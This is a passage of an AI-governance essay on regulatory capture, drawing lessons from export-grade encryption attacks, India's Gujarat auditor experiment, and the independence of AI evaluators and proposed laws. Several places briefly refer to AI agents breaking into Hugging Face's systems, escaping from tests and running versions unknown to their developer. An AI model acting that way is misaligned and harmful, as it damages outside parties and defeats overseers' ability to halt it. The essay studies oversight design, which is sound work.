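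The government relaxed most of these rules by 2000, but many websites still supported the weak encryption that exported browsers had needed, alongside strong encryption. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection would alter the browser's first message to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit key, which several popular browsers accepted because of a flaw. The attacker could break the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing.

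Scans at the time found 36.7% of websites with trusted certificates still supported the weak keys, as did 9.6% of the million most popular web addresses. Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack called Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It affected 8.4% of the million most popular sites. After a week of preparation, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

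These figures measure how many sites were exposed, not how many people had their messages read. The companies share the blame, since they had 15 years to delete the old code and the browser flaw was their own mistake. Still, export-grade encryption would not have existed without the export rules.

The case shows that a rule can be unsafe even if industry opposed it. A government can have its own reasons to weaken security, and intelligence agencies are well placed to influence rules on technology. An AI law might require every developer to build in a way for officials to shut a model down or read what its users ask. Anyone who stole that access could use it too, and it might remain in the software long after people had forgotten its purpose.

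The comparison with encryption doesn't extend to every restriction on AI. Strong encryption mainly protects people, although it also protects criminals. A model that finds software flaws is about as useful for attacking as for defending, so keeping it from some customers may well prevent attacks. Like the encryption rules, the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models cut off defenders, but they didn't require Anthropic to build a weakness into anything.

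### What the successes had in common

In nuclear power and web certificates, someone outside the regulated companies could put a company out of business and had shown they were willing to. The chemical association's policy allowed it to expel members, but an expelled company could go on making chemicals. The FAA had plenty of power, but Boeing's employees controlled much of the information the FAA needed to use it.

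King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The later evidence on certification makes me think the penalties and the information both have to concern the right thing. Responsible Care's auditors were outsiders, and they could presumably refuse a certificate, but they mostly looked at procedures. BP made a similar mistake before Deepwater Horizon. It could report that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, yet a refinery explosion in 2005 had killed 15 people. BP had paid much more attention to slips and falls than to the rare failures that destroy a refinery. An AI developer could likewise report fewer harmful answers from its chatbot while its agents became more likely to escape from a test.

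It also helps if the regulated company suffers from its own failures, as a nuclear operator does in a meltdown. This is only partly true of AI developers, because outsiders such as Hugging Face bear much of the harm when an agent breaks into their systems.

An independent enforcer and real penalties do not help if the rule itself is harmful. The export controls had both, and strict enforcement made the damage worse.

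We shouldn't infer a success rate from these cases. I count two successes and three failures, leaving aside Responsible Care's effect on accidents, but people remember the 737 MAX and DigiNotar because something went badly wrong, and hardly anyone studies an aircraft that passed its checks and never crashed. Even with three failures among five randomly chosen industries, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Results from other voluntary programmes are also mixed. Li and colleagues cite research in which companies improved after adopting ISO 14001, an environmental standard with outside certification, and other research in which ski resorts in a voluntary programme did no better than those outside it.

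## Safeguards against capture

The Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA had a conflict of interest because they were checking their own employer's work. Outside auditors have a milder form of this conflict if the company they audit chooses and pays them, because it may not rehire a strict auditor. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

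In the state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

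Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 233 of these, chosen at random, had to use auditors whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, nearly twice what other factories paid on average. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

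Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, which implies a rate of around 6%. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to cleaner than about 58% of the others. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

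Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. They already knew how to measure pollution, so the main problem with the old rules was that they gave auditors a financial incentive to misreport it.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, a factory could undermine a higher fee by secretly paying the auditor more, unless somebody rechecked the readings. The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could pollute less that day.

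### How independent are AI evaluators?

METR, the non-profit that studied the Hugging Face attack, now has staff inside Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. METR can publish its findings about risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on narrowly defined cuts, but METR can publicly question them. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication, so the evaluators seem to have won some concessions. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs permission to publish.

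Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which relies on donations but refuses any made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. METR raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organizations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. METR discloses that developers do give it free access to their models for its work.

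The personal ties are closer, as METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for financial auditors applied to it, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The publication rights agreed a month later make METR more useful to the public, but they don't remove that problem.

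*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces similar ties across many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent evaluation. People move between developers, charities and evaluators, and some investors in AI companies fund the charities that support the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel about a similar arrangement for oil companies. A blogger has alleged that Anthropic shares given to charity by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund METR. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares.

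A donor several steps removed has much less control over a report than a client who can cancel the next contract. METR also publicly contradicted part of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, which is some evidence that it will criticize a developer. But METR's own policy is that staff should consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would, so METR should publish how much of its budget comes from donors with large stakes in the companies it assesses.

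Accenture, a consulting company, has a more familiar conflict of interest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pool. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) confirms that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, so the widely reported figure is not simply a fee.

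More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September saying that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developers they assess. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it would fail this condition if much of that work involves Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole may meet that standard, but Faculty could easily come to depend on one large customer.

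| | Gujarat's new rules | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | A central pool | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Who rechecks the work | Independent engineers | No arrangement announced | No arrangement announced |
| Who gets the findings | The state regulator | The public, apart from permitted cuts | Still to be settled |

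### Copying Gujarat's rules

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The fund would stop one developer from punishing a strict evaluator by withholding its fee. But the Forum belongs to the developers, who might all prefer lenient evaluators. A public body should therefore hold the money and assign the evaluations.

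Rechecking is harder in AI than in Gujarat because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to escape from a test, whereas two engineers who test the same chimney should get similar numbers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could hide a known fault in a model and pay a bonus to evaluators who find it.

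Random assignment would also expose each evaluator to the secrets of several competitors, because there are few qualified evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds the design of its models partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers. Longer assignments would also help, since an evaluator who changed developers every few months would hardly have time to learn how one of them works.

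A developer that couldn't choose its evaluator could still make the evaluation shallow. To address this, Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes multiplying each tester's hours by a score for independence and a score for access. With his illustrative scores, 1,000 hours by a fully independent tester who can only send the model questions would count as 200, the same as 200 hours by an equally independent tester with full access to the model's internals. A developer could raise its total by paying for the same tests repeatedly, so Mehta would also discount repeated work.

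### Public experts and how to pay them

Officials depend less on a company's account of its model if they can test the model themselves. Wei and colleagues recommend public computing resources, better-paid technical staff and tighter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government. One of their interviewees said government conflict-of-interest reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices don't know how AI companies work. The paper's recommendations come from interviews and research on other industries, so there is little direct evidence of how well they would work for AI.

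More inspectors may achieve little by themselves. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, an earlier report by Duflo and colleagues, describes a separate part of the Gujarat experiment. Recently retired staff of the regulator doubled the number of inspections from two to four a year. In the preliminary analysis, factories received more citations for violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that the extra inspections had little effect because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. An AI regulator would likewise need to be able to act on what its testers find.

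A levy on developers could pay for the regulator's staff and protect them from companies that lobby legislators to cut its budget. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer that earns $40 billion would pay $40 million and one that earns $50 million would pay $50,000. This is much easier on small companies than a fixed fee. But the regulator would earn more when the industry does, so officials might hesitate to stop a profitable model. Companies could also dispute the bill. Google, for example, could argue that most of the money it makes with AI is really advertising revenue.

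### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group a formal role in enforcement. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies and have the same right to take a company to court. If officials became too friendly with a company, the group could expose their deal or sue the company itself. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted groups to compete for the role, because companies might otherwise win over the group that held it.

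If an AI regulator and a developer were discussing whether a break-in was serious enough to report, an association of hospitals would want to know, and it could afford a lawyer, unlike a member of the public with $5 at stake. Someone would have to vet the staff of any group given a seat in those discussions, because they would learn about unfixed flaws. Applicants for the seat should also have to disclose their donors, because a developer could fund a friendly group to apply.

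One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the most important stage of policymaking might be before anyone has drafted a law, when the companies with the most resources can shape how officials see the problem. Consulting more people at that stage takes time, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge is a drawback when AI changes so quickly.

### Small companies and expiry dates

Mehta would scale a developer's duties to the danger its model poses instead of exempting small companies, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. He multiplies the model's training computation by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many people and systems it can affect. A model trained with 10^26 operations and scoring 0.8 and 0.9 would have a result of 7.2 × 10^25. A model trained with a tenth of the computation and scoring 0.5 and 0.01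 would have a result of 5 × 10^22, which is 1,440 times lower, so its developer would have far lighter duties.

The formula alone would give a powerful model a score close to zero if nobody outside the company used it, yet one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Mehta therefore sets a minimum score for the reach of highly capable models. Companies would probably lobby over every number in the formula. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising the computing threshold for advanced models.

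An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule that no longer works or mainly protects established companies. But companies can also block the renewal of a useful rule, which is often easier than getting it repealed. Few people wanted to end the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected American companies that shared information about attacks, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. Congress revived it temporarily that November. AI laws should therefore put expiry dates on the privileges they give companies, such as antitrust exemptions, but keep safety duties in force and require regular reviews of them.

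### Courts and antitrust limits

Liability lets victims seek compensation in court even if a captured regulator does nothing. Its value depends on whether victims can discover who caused the harm and whether the developer can pay. Access to the AI agent's logs would help victims prove their case, and compulsory insurance would help cover the compensation. However, cases can take years, and the threat of being sued may lead developers to withhold useful products or spend heavily on lawyers.

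Developers could avoid liability by persuading legislators that any company with a safety certificate should be immune from lawsuits. This would be especially dangerous if the developer had chosen the certifier, since one lenient audit would then weaken both certification and liability. Instead, a court could treat the certificate as evidence of care and still let the victim show that the developer had ignored a known danger.

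An antitrust exemption needs limits so that it can't protect a cartel. Much like the federal antitrust statement of 2014, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let competitors share technical warnings but not fix prices, divide up markets or exchange plans for future competition. An AI exemption could copy these limits and also exclude discussions of release dates and the pace of development. Employees could still exchange such plans informally at a security meeting, so companies should keep minutes that antitrust officials can inspect. Small developers should receive the warnings too, or the exemption would give established companies a security advantage.

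### How actual laws and proposals compare

| Regime | Who sets the baseline | Who picks and pays the evaluator | Who can halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, recently signed | State law, with standards for auditors | The state oversees who is eligible | Nobody gains this power from the auditing rules |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | The state | Still open, though independent testing would be compulsory | The state, in an emergency |
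| Illinois's SB 315, enacted | State law | The developer hires the auditor | The auditor has no such power |
| European Union's AI Act | EU law, with details in a code of practice | Developers arrange outside tests; the European Commission can appoint its own experts | The Commission can request withdrawal, backed by fines |
| Australia's proposed regulator | The government, through legislated standards | Undecided | No power to halt a model announced |

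California's two laws create an auditing system for AI. According to Random Lengths News, SB 813 creates a framework for organizations that verify whether AI systems are safe, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and standards for their independence. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a similar system, in which governments would license private regulators that compete to supervise AI developers. Hadfield also advised California on its November recommendations. The state should disclose such links when it designs the standards, although her involvement isn't evidence of capture.

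A registry keeps out unqualified auditors, but Gujarat also certified its auditors, and 29% of their audits still contained false reports of compliance. California would do better to assign auditors from the registry than to let developers choose from it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that Illinois law will soon require developers to hire independent auditors. This is stricter than a voluntary audit, but it has the same weakness in a clearer form, because each auditor will still depend on the developer for future work.

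The European Union has the strongest powers already in law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models and test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mehta points out that the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out systems that a developer builds only for internal use, so these powers may not reach an agent that escapes from a company's private research.

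Australia's plan could avoid that gap. Piper Alderman reports that developers would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and allow independent evaluation. The new regulator would enforce the rules, and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. All six proposed duties match recommendations from a parliamentary committee, which makes it less likely that developers wrote them. But the government hasn't said what evaluators could examine, how it would protect commercial secrets or whether directors could face penalties, and these details could determine how strict the law is.

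### Who can say stop?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that outside evaluators can currently inspect AI systems and warn of dangers but can't stop a developer. They want an outside supervisor with the authority to halt a system, granted first by contract and later by law. Each company would also record who made an important decision, who challenged it and what happened next. The supervisor would see the full record, including the names of employees who objected, and the public would see a summary.

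Such a record would have been useful at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff advised that nobody needed to stop the hacking test. The record might not have changed the decision, but someone would have had to sign it. A company could respond by making its real decisions in unrecorded conversations, so the supervisor would need to interview employees privately.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to test their ability to stop a system, because nobody knows whether it works until it has been used. A drill could have revealed that OpenAI didn't know about every running version of its model. Companies could hold these drills in a test environment without cutting off customers.

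Officials can also misuse a power to halt models. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider presidential actions such as June's export controls on Anthropic's models less transparent and less stable than ordinary regulation. California could reduce the danger by limiting an emergency order to a few days, publishing the reasons and letting the developer appeal quickly to a court.

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency that would also cover competition and data protection. Developers might find it harder to capture than a body that dealt only with them, since other industries and consumer groups would also watch it. But it would take longer to set up, and its leaders might neglect AI security when another subject was in the news.

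### Would a more independent regulator know less?

A regulator that refused to hire developers' former staff, to stay independent, might not understand the models it supervised. METR faces a similar difficulty. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore has to compete with the developers for staff who understand those details.

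The need for expertise is a good reason not to ban former employees, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose or pay their evaluators. In Gujarat, the same auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer paid them. Paying AI evaluators from a shared pool would not make them less expert. The regulator would need to pay salaries close to those at developers, which is expensive, but a levy could cover the cost.

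Independent evaluators are more likely to lack knowledge when the information exists only inside the company. A law can give them access to training records and the right to question staff, but employees may tell a colleague things they wouldn't tell an inspector. As a compromise, Mehta suggests that developers' technical staff take turns serving on review groups and step aside when their own company is under review. This would bring in current knowledge, though a reviewer from Google might be too harsh on OpenAI, or too lenient in the hope of similar treatment later. Independent members should therefore hold a majority and make the final decision.
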